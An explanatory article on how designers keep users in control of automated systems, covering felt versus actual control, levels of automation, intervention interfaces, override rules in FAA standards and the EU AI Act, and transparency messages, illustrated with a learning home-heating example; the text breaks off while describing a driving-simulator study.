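# Keeping users in control of highly automated systems: interruption, transparency and paternalism

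## What it means to feel in control of an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task, including some of its decisions, without step-by-step commands. Examples include elevators, thermostats, driver-assistance systems and programs that do office work. *Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), instead defines automation as doing, wholly or partly, something that a human operator used to do or could conceivably do. How users keep control of such systems is an old question in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. The question covers both what users can actually change and how it feels to live or work with a machine that acts for long stretches on its own, because people may come to feel that the machine is managing them.

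A heating system might use motion sensors to learn, over a few weeks, when residents are usually out. It lowers the temperature when it predicts an empty home and raises it shortly before it predicts a return. Most days, the residents don't notice. But if one of them stays home with a cold and lies still in bed, the system turns the heating down as if nobody were there.

### Felt control and actual control

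Felt control is a person's sense that they can influence what a system does. Psychologists also speak of perceived control, which Wallston (2014, *Perceived control*) describes as a belief that one can determine one's own states and behaviour, influence one's environment or bring about desired outcomes. Actual control is the ability to change or stop what a system does in time to matter. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) analysed more than 100 terms related to control and sorted them partly by whether they refer to objective control, subjective control or experiences of control.

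Suppose the resident turns a dial in the hallway. The boiler clicks on, the bedroom warms, and she feels in control. But the installer never connected the dial, and the software had scheduled heat for that hour anyway, so she had no actual control. Now suppose the dial does work, but it has no light and makes no sound, and the old radiators need forty minutes to warm the room. After ten minutes she gives up and concludes that nothing she does has any effect, even though she does control the heating. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) uses thermostats to show how feedback can help people feel the control they have. With the good thermostat he describes, residents see the room temperature and the current setting, and when they change the setting, they hear the heating start or see a light come on.

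Actual control can also come in degrees. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, set out two ways to put a number on it. The traditional "difference metric" subtracts the probability of the desired outcome given one response from its probability given another. For the dial:

control = P(warm room | dial turned up) − P(warm room | dial left alone)

Suppose the room warms up within an hour 95% of the time when the resident turns the dial, and 20% of the time when she leaves it alone. Her control is the difference, 75 percentage points. With the unconnected dial, the two probabilities are equal and her control is zero.

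Critics object that this measure confuses control with predictability. Suppose a room has two unlabelled buttons, one for warmer and one for cooler, whose wiring swaps at random every night. Each button brings warmth half the time, so the difference metric is zero, yet on any given morning the resident's choice determines whether the room warms or cools. Cramer and colleagues favour the "make-a-difference metric", which is the share of all pairs of options in which the two options lead to different outcomes. Two buttons with different effects score 100%. Adding a third button that duplicates one of them lowers the score to 67%, because only two of the three pairs now differ.

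A resident who can only press a button and hope it works would hardly feel in control. Work on "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, sets stricter conditions. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people need not only the right to operate a system but also an understanding of how it reaches its decisions, means of intervention that work, and enough time to use them. By that standard, an override three menus deep in an app gives a resident very little control if she has never heard of it.

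Wallston holds that the health benefits researchers associate with control are linked more to feeling in control than to actually having it. This gives designers a reason to care about whether users feel in control, but also a reason to install a dial that isn't connected to anything.

### Agency, interruption, information and paternalism

The sense of agency is narrower than felt control. It is the experience of causing an action and, through it, its effects, as when someone flips a light switch and feels that they made the room brighter, to use the example that Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, gives. The review *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* separates this experience from a mere belief that one could act. The resident lying in bed may be quite sure that she could turn the heat up, and so have felt control. She has a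 sense of agency over the warmth only once she has turned the dial. (Researchers measure it with ratings and with indirect signs, such as how short the delay between an act and its effect seems.)

Kong proposes that people can feel agency over decisions as well as movements and outcomes. If an app proposes 17 degrees and the resident taps "yes", she clearly made the tap but may not feel that she made the decision. Interface designers were interested in such feelings long before automation became as extensive as it is now. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) write in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* that the field has long considered the feeling of control central to how people experience technology. One of Shneiderman's rules of interface design, which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* cites, is based on the premise that users "strongly desire the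 sense that they are in charge of the system".

Interruptibility means that a user can halt an action while it is running. A dishwasher is interruptible if the owner can stop the cycle to add another plate. The heating system is interruptible if the resident can stop the nine o'clock cooling after it has begun. An intervention is a limited change to a running automated process, which then resumes its normal course. For example, the resident might add two hours of warmth on Tuesday, and the heating would return to its usual timetable on Wednesday.

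Transparency about actions means telling users what the system is doing, is about to do or has done, such as "Heating down to 16 degrees at 9:00." An explanation gives the reason, such as "No movement since 7:40." Neither message changes the temperature, but the explanation may help the resident change it, since she now knows that getting up and walking past the sensor might be enough. The power to override a system can be of little use without information. Shneiderman gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic flight-control system that the manual did not mention. Pilots had no training in how to switch from it to manual override.

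The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interference by a state or an individual with another person, against that person's will, on the claim that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm. By this definition, a heating system looks paternalistic if it refuses to warm the bedroom above 19 degrees because cool rooms are good for sleep, when the resident wants 22. If it refuses because the energy supplier wants to cut peak demand, she may be just as cold and annoyed, but nobody is claiming to act for her good.

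Pallas and Spiekermann (2005), in *Technology Paternalism*, applied the idea to machines. They used the term for autonomous action by a technology that is said to be for the user's good, but that limits freedom and that the user cannot easily overrule. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, similarly worried that homes and workplaces with built-in computing can limit people's freedom, even though designers often intend them to give people more freedom and control.

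### The ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to describe how people and computers divide decisions comes from research on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Most people know the list in a condensed wording from 2000. Five of the levels are enough to place the heating system on this scale.

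| Level | Condensed wording: the computer ... | What happens on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "offers no assistance" | The resident turns every radiator up or down by hand. |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | A message proposes less heat; nothing changes until she taps "yes". |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | A message gives her ten minutes to object. |
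| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The temperature drops and a message follows. |
| 10 | "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | The temperature drops, without a message, and no setting will raise it. |

At level 5, the computer needs the resident's approval before it turns down her heat, while at level 6 it turns the heat down unless she objects, so a resident who is asleep loses her heat only at level 6. Designers call the first arrangement opt-in and the second opt-out. Levels 7 to 9 give her the same power over the temperature and differ only in reporting. The computer always informs her at level 7, only if she asks at level 8, and only if its own program selects the event at level 9. The scale therefore combines permission and information in a single number, although a designer could vary them separately.

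Interruption has no clear place on the list. The original, more detailed table described level 6 as informing the human "in plenty of time to stop it". But Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) observed in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the functions the table assigned to the human did not include stopping anything. They also doubted that the levels form a true ranking. A person who picks from a list of options seems to hold the power, but that is less obvious if the computer has filtered the list and the person has no other way to learn what was possible.

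Some of these faults come from how later readers used the list. Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". For the heating system, that would be one decision to lower the temperature, not managing the heating all winter. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and the 1978 report never offered them as design guidance.

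Many designers took from the list the assumption that more automation means less human control. If the options lie on one line between full human control and full computer control, giving the computer more control means giving the human less. Shneiderman finds the same trade-off in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars, and admits that his own textbook repeated it. At level 10 the assumption is true by definition, because the wording includes "ignoring the human", but a highly automated system may not have to ignore anyone.

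### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman replied that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a product can be high or low on each. A bicycle has little automation and gives its rider a lot of control, which is much of the pleasure of riding it. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control when it inflates, because a crash leaves no time for it. A mousetrap is low on both. A phone camera is high on both. It sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, previews the result, and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

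One product like the camera is enough to refute the claim that more automation must mean less control, but it doesn't show how often designers can combine high automation with high control. Shneiderman thinks they should aim for both often but not always, and that tasks such as deploying an airbag should be left to the machine.

Shneiderman also compares four designs for a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A drip bag that delivers a set amount is low on both automation and human control. A machine that chooses the dose from body sensors and the time of day adds automation but little control. A trigger that the patient squeezes adds control, but the device typically enforces a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose suitable doses, and gives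 patients information on why limits matter. He rates this design high on human control, even though it won't give patients more than the limits allow.

A learning heating system without an override resembles the machine-chosen dose. Adding a dial that works immediately and a display of what the system will do next gives users more control without reducing automation.

Shneiderman gives no measure of either dimension of his framework and leaves objective measures to future research. He concedes that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom act, and that they may lose skills they need when automation fails. In those cases, more automation does reduce control over months, even if the design itself does not. His examples also do not always separate felt from actual control. He writes that users of elevators and cameras "think of themselves as operating these devices", which describes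 how they feel, but an elevator passenger chooses a floor and algorithms decide nearly everything else. Even so, *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) still presents the framework as part of the foundation for human-centered AI.

### Four positions on the heating system

If automation and control can vary separately, designers of the heating system have a choice to make, and they get conflicting advice.

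One position is that people should be able to interrupt the system. The resident should be able to stop the cooling at any moment or adjust it for a while, and knowing she can should make her feel in control even in weeks when she never touches the dial. Another position is that people should be told what is happening. On this view, the cold radiators on Tuesday bothered her largely because they were a surprise, and a message giving the reason would have made them feel less like an imposition.

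A third position is that systems should not override people for their own good. A system may advise against heating the bedroom to 22 degrees, but it should comply if the resident insists. Pallas and Spiekermann proposed a general "right for the last word" of this kind.

The opposing view is that a good system should act without asking. Pattie Maes defended such systems in a published debate with Shneiderman in 1997, which Hornbæk and colleagues recount. Her software agents would know a user's habits and preferences and act on them unprompted. Applied to heating, the argument is that residents bought the system so they wouldn't have to think about radiators, and every question it asks makes them do some of that thinking again.

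The positions disagree about different things. Advocates of interruption and of information can disagree about whether knowing what a system does makup for being unable to change it. Those who want systems to act without asking doubt that people need to exercise control to feel it, or that they want it much once the results are good. The dispute over paternalism is partly moral, since someone could accept that the cooler bedroom is better for the resident and still deny that this entitles a machine to refuse her. There is less conflict over whether the dial should exist than the 1997 debate might suggest, since Maes and Shneiderman came to agree that users should be able to manipulate software agents directly.

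## The case for letting users interrupt and adjust automation

If a heating system's automation can only be switched on or off, a resident who stays in bed with a cold must either put up with the house cooling down or switch the automation off and remember to switch it back on later. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) proposed another kind of control, in which the system runs on its own by default and the user intervenes only in exceptional situations, by pausing the process or changing part of it.

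Many central heating systems already have a simple way to interrupt the automation, the "party button", which Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling describe in *Intervention and EUD*. Pressing it keeps the house warm for one night, and the usual timetable resumes the next day. A learning system would struggle to make this adjustment by itself, because parties are rare and it can't infer from the residents' habits how long the guests will stay.

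### Automation by default

Schmidt and Herrmann start from a problem known from airline pilots, that people find it hard to watch a machine that works well for hours and then react in a crisis. People also have little reason to watch a machine while it does what they want, and nobody could control a house full of devices in detail. But designers can't foresee everything that users will need, so users still need a way to step in.

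The article also presents intervention as a help to developers, who can pay less attention to rare exceptions and automate more because users make up for what the system doesn't know. But a heating company might then never design its system to recognise when a resident is sick, because she can press a button to intervene. She would have to manage the heating herself when she is least fit to do it.

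There is also a tension in the argument, because people who are bad at monitoring may well miss the moment when they should intervene. Schmidt and Herrmann want interfaces to provide "unobtrusive awareness" of automated processes, so that users can notice an exception without watching for it. This will be easier for problems a resident can feel without any display, such as a cold bedroom, than for problems she can't, such as a wrong payment leaving her account.

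### The self-parking car

The article's main example compares three ways of parking. In an ordinary car, the driver assesses the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds and corrects the steering, acceleration or braking. Over a one-minute manoeuvre, that is 120 to 600 assessments. In a car with parking assistance, she takes two steps, choosing a space and starting the procedure. With an autonomous car, she gets out and the car finds a space by itself. The three differ in what Schmidt and Herrmann call "granularity of control", the number of actions a user needs to get the result she wants.

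Intervening means going back to finer control for a while. Herrmann (2026) gives examples from automated parking in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a book chapter he posted as a preprint in July 2026. The driver might see a group of preschoolers coming and pause the car until they have passed. If she notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she could take over and park by hand, tell the car to change direction further from the tree just this once, or press a button for each change of direction and leave the rest to the car. She could also stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, although Herrmann would want the car to remember the obstacle so that she doesn't have to stay there.

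Even if an autonomous car keeps its steering wheel and pedals, its designers must decide how it should interpret a passenger's use of them. Suppose a passenger presses the accelerator and then lifts her foot. Schmidt and Herrmann point out that she might want to slow down, or she might want the car to control its own speed again. A change of route is just as ambiguous. She may be taking a different road today, or her workplace may have moved. The interface has to make clear whether a change is temporary or permanent.

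### Six design principles

Schmidt and Herrmann derived six principles for such interfaces by asking how each of Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design changes when users seldom interact with a system. The heating examples here are illustrations.

- Expectability and predictability: automated behaviour should not surprise users, and they should understand how it develops. If the heating normally goes down at nine, it shouldn't go down at seven without a reason that the resident can find.
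- Communicate options for interventions: users should be able to see what they can change in the current situation, without constant prompts. The party button is no use to a resident who thinks it plays music.
- Exploration of interventions: users should be able to try things out safely, for example with a simulation or a preview. The resident could see what two more hours of warmth would cost before she asks for them.
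- Easy reversal of automated and intervention actions: users need a simple way to reverse the effects of what the system did, and also of what they did to it.
- Minimize required attention: the system should demand as little notice as possible while things go well.
- Communicate how control is shared: users should be able to tell what the machine is controlling, what they are controlling, and who is responsible for what.

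Some of these principles conflict. A display that constantly showed every option would bring back the monitoring that automation was meant to remove, while one that showed nothing would leave users unaware that they could intervene. Schmidt and Herrmann call this the "feedback dilemma". They suggest minimal feedback in regular use and detailed feedback during an intervention.

The principles are based on argument and examples, not tests. Herrmann, apparently writing around 2024, knew of no empirical studies that had derived requirements for these interfaces, and found only isolated features, such as the party button, rather than a complete interface. He also says laboratory studies are difficult because interventions respond to exceptions, which researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. Whether being able to intervene makes people feel more in control is therefore a separate question,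 which experiments with simpler controls can address.

### From running processes to single decisions

The 2017 proposal dealt with real-time processes, such as driving or heating. At work, AI systems often decide one case at a time. For example, a warehouse system decides to reorder some goods, or a fraud detection system flags a person, and then a clerk or another program carries out the decision. Herrmann extends the concept to these systems by letting the user reject or change one decision while the system continues to make the others. He considers a veto essential where decisions can harm people, for example if a system wrongly flags people for fraud because they have dual citizenship.

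His taxonomy has six levels for each type of system, in order of the mental effort that he expects from the user.

| Level | What the user does | Example in a running process | Example in case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects a decision, and the system resumes later | Parking stops until children have passed | An order of goods waits until a storm is over |
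| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes a decision | The driver steers past a construction site | The user enters special requirements in an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current situation | The car goes more slowly through beautiful scenery | Certain goods lose their priority for delivery |
| 4 | Changes something to explore the effects | The user raises an alarm threshold to see whether a warning was needed | A route planner avoids one road to test whether deliveries get faster |
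| 5 | Changes future behaviour for a limited period or type of case | The garden gets less water for several days | Some orders wait until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes and considers side effects | Several appliances wait until the sun is back | An order waits for a court ruling, although other deliveries depend on it |

Herrmann ranks the levels by how much planning they require. At level 1, the user mainly has to decide when the system should resume. At level 3, she has to anticipate the effect of a new threshold, and at level 4 she also has to watch the result and adjust her plan. Level 5 is harder because the effects come later, and level 6 is harder because they spread to other processes.

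Herrmann derived this order from action regulation theory, a psychological theory of how people set goals, plan, act and use feedback. He did not measure anyone's effort, and the order looks doubtful in some cases. Steering by hand through a busy construction site (level 2) may well take more effort than telling a garden system to use less water this week (level 5). The boundaries between levels are also loose, since Herrmann puts the short command "slow down" at level 2 but driving slowly through beautiful scenery at level 3. The taxonomy is more convincing as a list of options that designers might offer than as a measure of effort.

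An industrial example shows how a user might combine the options. An AI system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The plant operator has a spare pump ready, so she ignores the warning and waits to see whether the pump fails. She might then raise the threshold for fluctuations that count as a defect. Before relying on the new threshold, she could check whether the system would still have caught the failures it correctly predicted in the past. This would teach her about both the system and the pump. Such experiments are useful because, according to Herrmann, new predictive maintenance systems often give many false alarms.

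But the operator may be afraid to ignore a warning if her employer will blame her for a breakdown. Herrmann argues that companies have to permit, encourage and back interventions, and make clear who may carry them out. Without that support, a reject button gives an employee much less control than it appears to.

### Shutdowns, workarounds and reconfiguration

Automatic braking in trucks shows why Herrmann doesn't want to rely on an off switch. The system may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. Schmidt and Herrmann write that such drivers regularly cause accidents. Herrmann instead proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, after which the system switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

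During an intervention, the system stays active in the background and can resume at once. An emergency stop ends the process, and starting again may be slow and expensive, so people may let a process run even when they have doubts.

With a workaround, the user gets around the system's limits without changing the system. For example, a resident might hold a cold cloth against the thermostat to make the heating come on. The line between workarounds and interventions isn't very sharp, though. The driver who stands in front of the tree also tricks a sensor, yet Herrmann counts this as an intervention. The difference seems to be whether the designers planned for the action, so that the system can recognise it and return to normal afterwards.

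Reconfiguration has a lasting effect on the system. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for the amount of water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup, so that the next person can count on the usual coffee, and a reconfiguration if it changes every later cup as well. When almost everyone adds water, someone should reconfigure the machine to use more by default.

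The same goes for a party button that residents press several times a week. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that systems record interventions and use them to propose new settings, or to help users make changes themselves. (The "EUD" in their title stands for end-user development, in which people without programming training modify their own software.) They also see a privacy risk, because a record of when someone chose to withhold or delete data may be more sensitive than ordinary usage data.

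The time limit lets users safely forget about an intervention, but it also prevents them from using one to make a lasting change. A resident who never wants her bedroom below 18 degrees should not have to say so every night. She needs access to the settings as well as a button for exceptions.

### When an interruption comes in time

A stop button gives actual control only if the user can stop the system before it is too late:

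time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the effect cannot be undone

The time to act has to include any delay before the system responds. In one example, the heating goes down while the resident is ill in bed, and six hours (an illustrative figure) in a cold room would make her illness worse. In another, an office program pays an invoice to the wrong account by instant bank transfer.

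| | Heating turned down | Payment sent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 60 minutes, when the room feels cold | 5 minutes, when she reads the notification |
| Time to decide | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to act, including the response | 41 minutes, because the radiators are slow | 30 seconds |
| Total | 103 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Time until the effect cannot be undone | 360 minutes | 10 seconds |

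The user deals with the payment about sixteen times faster than with the heating, but she is still far too late. Even an instant stop button would save only 30 seconds. The designer could instead hold each payment for 15 minutes before sending it, which would give her enough time. But if she is in an hour-long meeting, the money will be gone when she comes out. For large payments, it may be better to send nothing until she approves, which changes the arrangement from opt-out to opt-in.

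Waiting for a user to intervene can also be harmful. Herrmann and colleagues discuss a floor sensor that calls for help when an elderly person falls. In one of their designs, the person can cancel a false alarm by entering a five-digit code within one minute, but only once an hour. If help sets out only after that minute, a longer window would prevent more unnecessary visits but delay help after every real fall. The researchers also describe giving a relative 5 to 10 minutes to enter the code, or letting the relative phone the service to try to stop the procedure.

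In some cases, people have too little time to intervene. The *Automation* chapter in the 2003 edition of the US aviation agency's design standard gives rough figures for how fast people respond to a malfunction. Someone watching only that function can respond within one second, while someone busy with another task needs several seconds. At 80 kilometres an hour, a truck travels about 22 metres in one second and 89 metres in four, so a system that waited for the driver's approval before emergency braking would often brake too late. Even when people have enough time to intervene, they sometimes fail to do so.

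### Stopping, undoing and resuming

Stopping an automated task immediately is not always best. Suppose an office program is moving a customer to a new insurance policy, and it cancels the old policy before it buys the new one. If the user presses "stop" between the two steps, the customer has no insurance, which is worse than if the program had finished or never started.

Designers can deal with half-finished actions in several ways. They can change the order, so that the program buys the new policy before it cancels the old one. They can treat several steps as a unit that takes effect fully or not at all, as database engineers do with transactions. Or they can define safe stopping points and offer both "stop now" and "stop after this step". Herrmann and colleagues cite a similar demand from data protection, where Rost and Bock wanted people to be able to interrupt data flows without disrupting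 the overall process. The right stopping point depends on the situation. A parking car should stop at once for the preschoolers, but if it is blocking a lane and another car is approaching, it may be safer to clear the lane first.

Even a well-timed stop doesn't undo what has already happened. If a program has moved 217 of 400 files, pausing it leaves the files in two places, and the user needs to know which ones are where. Undoing the move means putting the 217 files back. Some actions can't be reversed, but Schmidt and Herrmann note that their impact may still be reversible. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, though the recipient may refuse. A button for this should be labelled "request refund", since "undo" would overstate users' control.

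Designers also have to decide when the automation resumes. A timer works well enough for the party button, but less well for the fall detector. The resident might pause the detector while her visiting grandchildren roll around on the floor. If she forgets to switch it back on, nobody may notice if she falls that evening. A two-hour timer might run out during the visit or long after the children have left. Herrmann and colleagues suggest resuming monitoring once she is alone, which works only if the system can reliably detect that.

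Schmidt and Herrmann say that users should not have to remember what the system was doing before they intervened. Herrmann adds that users should clearly see that the automation has resumed. Otherwise they may experience mode confusion, which means being wrong about whether the automation is on or what it is doing. The system should also check that its old plan still makes sense, since there may be a ball behind the car after the preschoolers have passed.

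Herrmann would also let designers configure a system to automatically end a user's intervention if it might lead to danger. This could prevent accidents, but the user would keep control only while the system classifies her actions as safe. A false alarm would take control away from her just when she needs it.

An intervention can also affect other people. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a teenager who tells a smart home to keep the blinds down until 2 p.m. If the command applies to the whole house, family members who rely on daylight to wake them will oversleep. An intervention therefore needs a limited scope as well as a limited duration. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that other people affected by an intervention should be able to see it, negotiate about it and sometimes change it.

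### Physical controls

A control that moves by itself could show when automation has taken over or resumed. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues argue for such controls in *Bring Buttons Back* (2026). They object that touchscreens and menus hide what automated systems are doing and make it harder to step in. Their examples include the collision of the USS John S. McCain, a US Navy ship with steering and throttle controls inside digital menus, and the Volkswagen ID.4, whose owners in 2024 reported unintended acceleration caused by touch-sensitive controls on the steering wheel. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, has announced that cars will need physical controls for certain functions to get its highest rating.

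The paper proposes buttons, switches and knobs that both the user and the system can move. When the automation turns on a light, the switch on the wall flips too, and the resident can flip it back as she would any other switch. Motorised sliders on audio mixing desks already work this way. A heating dial could turn itself down at nine o'clock, and the resident could see the change and reverse it in the same place. However, she could not reach the dial if she were ill in bed. Herrmann suggests that users should also be able to intervene from phones, tablets or computers.

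Goedicke and colleagues also have more ambitious ideas. A cover could open over an emergency stop button when a chemical plant becomes unstable but is still within safe limits. A button that connects a generator to the power grid could become easier to press as the generator gets in step with the grid. The button for a convertible's roof could disappear while the car is moving. This last idea fits awkwardly with the aim of keeping people in control, because a user can overcome a stiff button by pressing harder but can't press one that has disappeared. Goedicke and colleagues allow for limits that users can override, but don't require all limits to work that way.

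There is little evidence for the proposal so far. Accidents with touchscreens don't show that controls which move by themselves would be safer, and Goedicke and colleagues cite inadequate training as another factor in the McCain collision. The designs are still mainly a concept with early prototypes, and Goedicke and colleagues say they need more robust hardware before anyone can establish how well these controls work.

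### What standards and laws require

Some organisations already require ways to override automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out its rules in the *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016), which covers systems the agency buys or develops, including those for air traffic control. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) lists the standard's automation rules and proposes a revision.

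Under the 2016 rules, automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role". Designers must provide override and backup controls wherever automation is critical to the integrity of the system or lives depend on it. The rules also recommend against letting automation veto users' actions and leave them without an override, unless the user doesn't have enough time to make a decision. This exception leaves designers to judge how much time is enough. Ahlstrom stresses that applying the standard takes expert judgment.

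The 2003 edition recommended keeping the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. It also warned of problems when the automation's built-in options don't fit the situation and the user has no others. Cardosi and colleagues would tighten one recommendation so that designers must provide an override when users need to operate outside normal tolerances. They would also add that operators should be able to take back functions they have delegated to the automation. But their checklist doesn't include a new place in the automation chapter for the rules on the command role and on vetoes.

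Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 thus covers both running processes and single decisions, and it addresses the problem of unsafe stopping points. Unlike Herrmann, it doesn't require automation to resume by itself after an intervention.

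These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. These systems include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. An ordinary home heating system would normally fall outside these rules. Even where the duties apply, they give the power to intervene to whoever oversees the system. If a bank's AI rejects a loan application, a bank employee may be able to override the decision, but Article 14 does not give the applicant that power.

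## The case for telling users what the system does and why

In the example of the sick resident, her bedroom took 103 minutes to get warm again, and for the first 60 she didn't know that the heating had gone down. A message on her phone at nine o'clock would have saved her most of that hour without any change to the boiler, radiators or dial. Advocates of keeping users informed also hold that people accept automation more readily, and direct it better, when they can follow what it does and why.

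### Early demands for intelligible systems

Around 2000, many computer scientists were working on "context-aware" systems, which use sensors to infer what people are doing and act on the inference. As Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), sensors miss much of what matters to people. An air conditioner can measure the temperature of a room, but not whether the room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a jog. She has to decide that herself, and to decide well she needs to understand the system. Bellotti and Edwards therefore wanted each system to show its users what it has inferred, on what evidence, and what it is doing as a result, a property they called intelligibility.

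An ordinary thermostat already provides some transparency. If the room is hot but the display shows a reasonable setting, the resident can work out that the air conditioner is faulty. Without the display, she might keep turning the dial.

The essay was partly a criticism of a popular way of building software, in which one component does the sensing and another acts on the result. Suppose the motion sensor's software passes on only the conclusion "nobody home". The app on the resident's phone then can't show her that the conclusion rests on a lack of movement since 7:40. Designers have to plan for explanations when they build the system, because they can't add them later by improving the screen.

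A year later, *Making Sense of Sensing Systems* (Bellotti, Back and colleagues, 2002) set out five questions that users of a sensing system need to be able to answer. On a desktop computer, familiar conventions help users answer them. A flashing cursor, for example, shows that the computer is ready and where the text will go. A motion sensor has no cursor, so the heating system's designers would have to find another way to give users this kind of information.

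- Address: how do I address the system? The resident does so whenever she walks past a sensor, whether she means to or not.
- Attention: how do I know that it is attending to me? A sensor without a light gives her no sign that it has registered her.
- Action: how do I get it to do what I want? She may want to warm the bedroom but not the hall.
- Alignment: how do I know that it is doing the right thing? For the first half hour, a slow radiator feels much like a broken one.
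- Accident: how do I avoid mistakes or recover from them? She needs to notice an error while she can still correct it.

Bellotti and colleagues modelled these five questions on conversation, and most of them assume that the user wants something and starts the exchange. But the heating system acts at nine o'clock without being asked, so its users also need to know what it will do next and why. The earlier essay covers this better than the questions do.

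Both papers argue from examples, but not all of the examples show that information reassures people. One of the 2001 essay's authors found out only afterwards that an experimental system had been recording her movements around the laboratory, and incidents like this annoyed several researchers there. But at Apple, a program that played a sound whenever someone opened a colleague's shared folders disturbed some of the people who heard it, because they hadn't realised how often strangers looked at their files.

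### "Strong, silent" automation

Researchers who studied failures of workplace automation had already made a similar demand. "Strong, silent" automation has the authority to do a great deal but gives little sign of what it is doing. According to *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011), which takes the point from the researcher David Woods, such a system ends up with only two modes, fully automatic and fully manual. Operators who can't see how the automation is handling a problem can't correct its course, so if it does badly, they tend to interrupt it and take over the whole problem.

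Schmidt and Herrmann designed interventions to spare users the choice between accepting what an automated system does and switching it off. Even with good controls, users may still face that choice if the system doesn't explain what it is doing. Suppose the heating has a party button, a timer and a dial in every room, but the bedroom is cold. If the system has inferred that nobody is home, the resident can walk past the sensor. If it has detected an open window, she can close the window. If the boiler has failed, she can call the installer. But if she doesn't know which of these has happened, she may well switch the whole system to manual.

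*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability means users can see what the automation is doing and will do next. Directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

Showing users what a system is doing doesn't make up for giving them no way to change it. For *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers*, Avdic and Vermeulen (2019) interviewed 12 smart speaker owners, one of whom had been on holiday when his speaker turned on the lights at home. He could see on his phone that they were on but couldn't turn them off, and they stayed on for a week. He worried about what would have happened if it had turned on an oven instead.

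### Five kinds of message

"Keeping the user informed" can mean several things, and each lets the resident do something different.

| Kind of message | Example | What the resident can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | "Bedroom 18 degrees, target 16." | Notice the change before she feels cold, and tell a lowered setting from a broken boiler |
| Next action | "Heating down to 16 degrees at 9:00." | Prevent the change instead of reversing it |
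| Reason | "No movement since 7:40." | Remove the cause, by walking past the sensor today or moving it so that it covers the bed |
| Confidence | "80% sure that nobody is home." | Judge whether to check, or require more certainty before the system acts |
| Record of past actions | "Lowered at 9:00 on 18 of 20 weekdays. Raised again by hand on 3, all Tuesdays." | See that it goes wrong on the day she works from home, and change the Tuesday timetable |

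A message about confidence is neither transparency about actions nor an explanation, since it describes how far to rely on an inference.

The messages also differ in how long they stay useful. If the resident reads at 8:30 that the heating will go down at nine, she can keep the room warm and avoid the 41-minute wait for the radiators. At 9:30 the same message is no more useful than one about the current state. A reason can help her both before and after the action, and a record becomes more useful over the following weeks.

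### Actions and reasons in a driving simulator

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared telling drivers what the car was about to do with telling them why. In a simulator at Stanford University, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically when, for example, a pedestrian stepped into the road. Just before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. A second group heard the reason, "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard both, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth heard no message.

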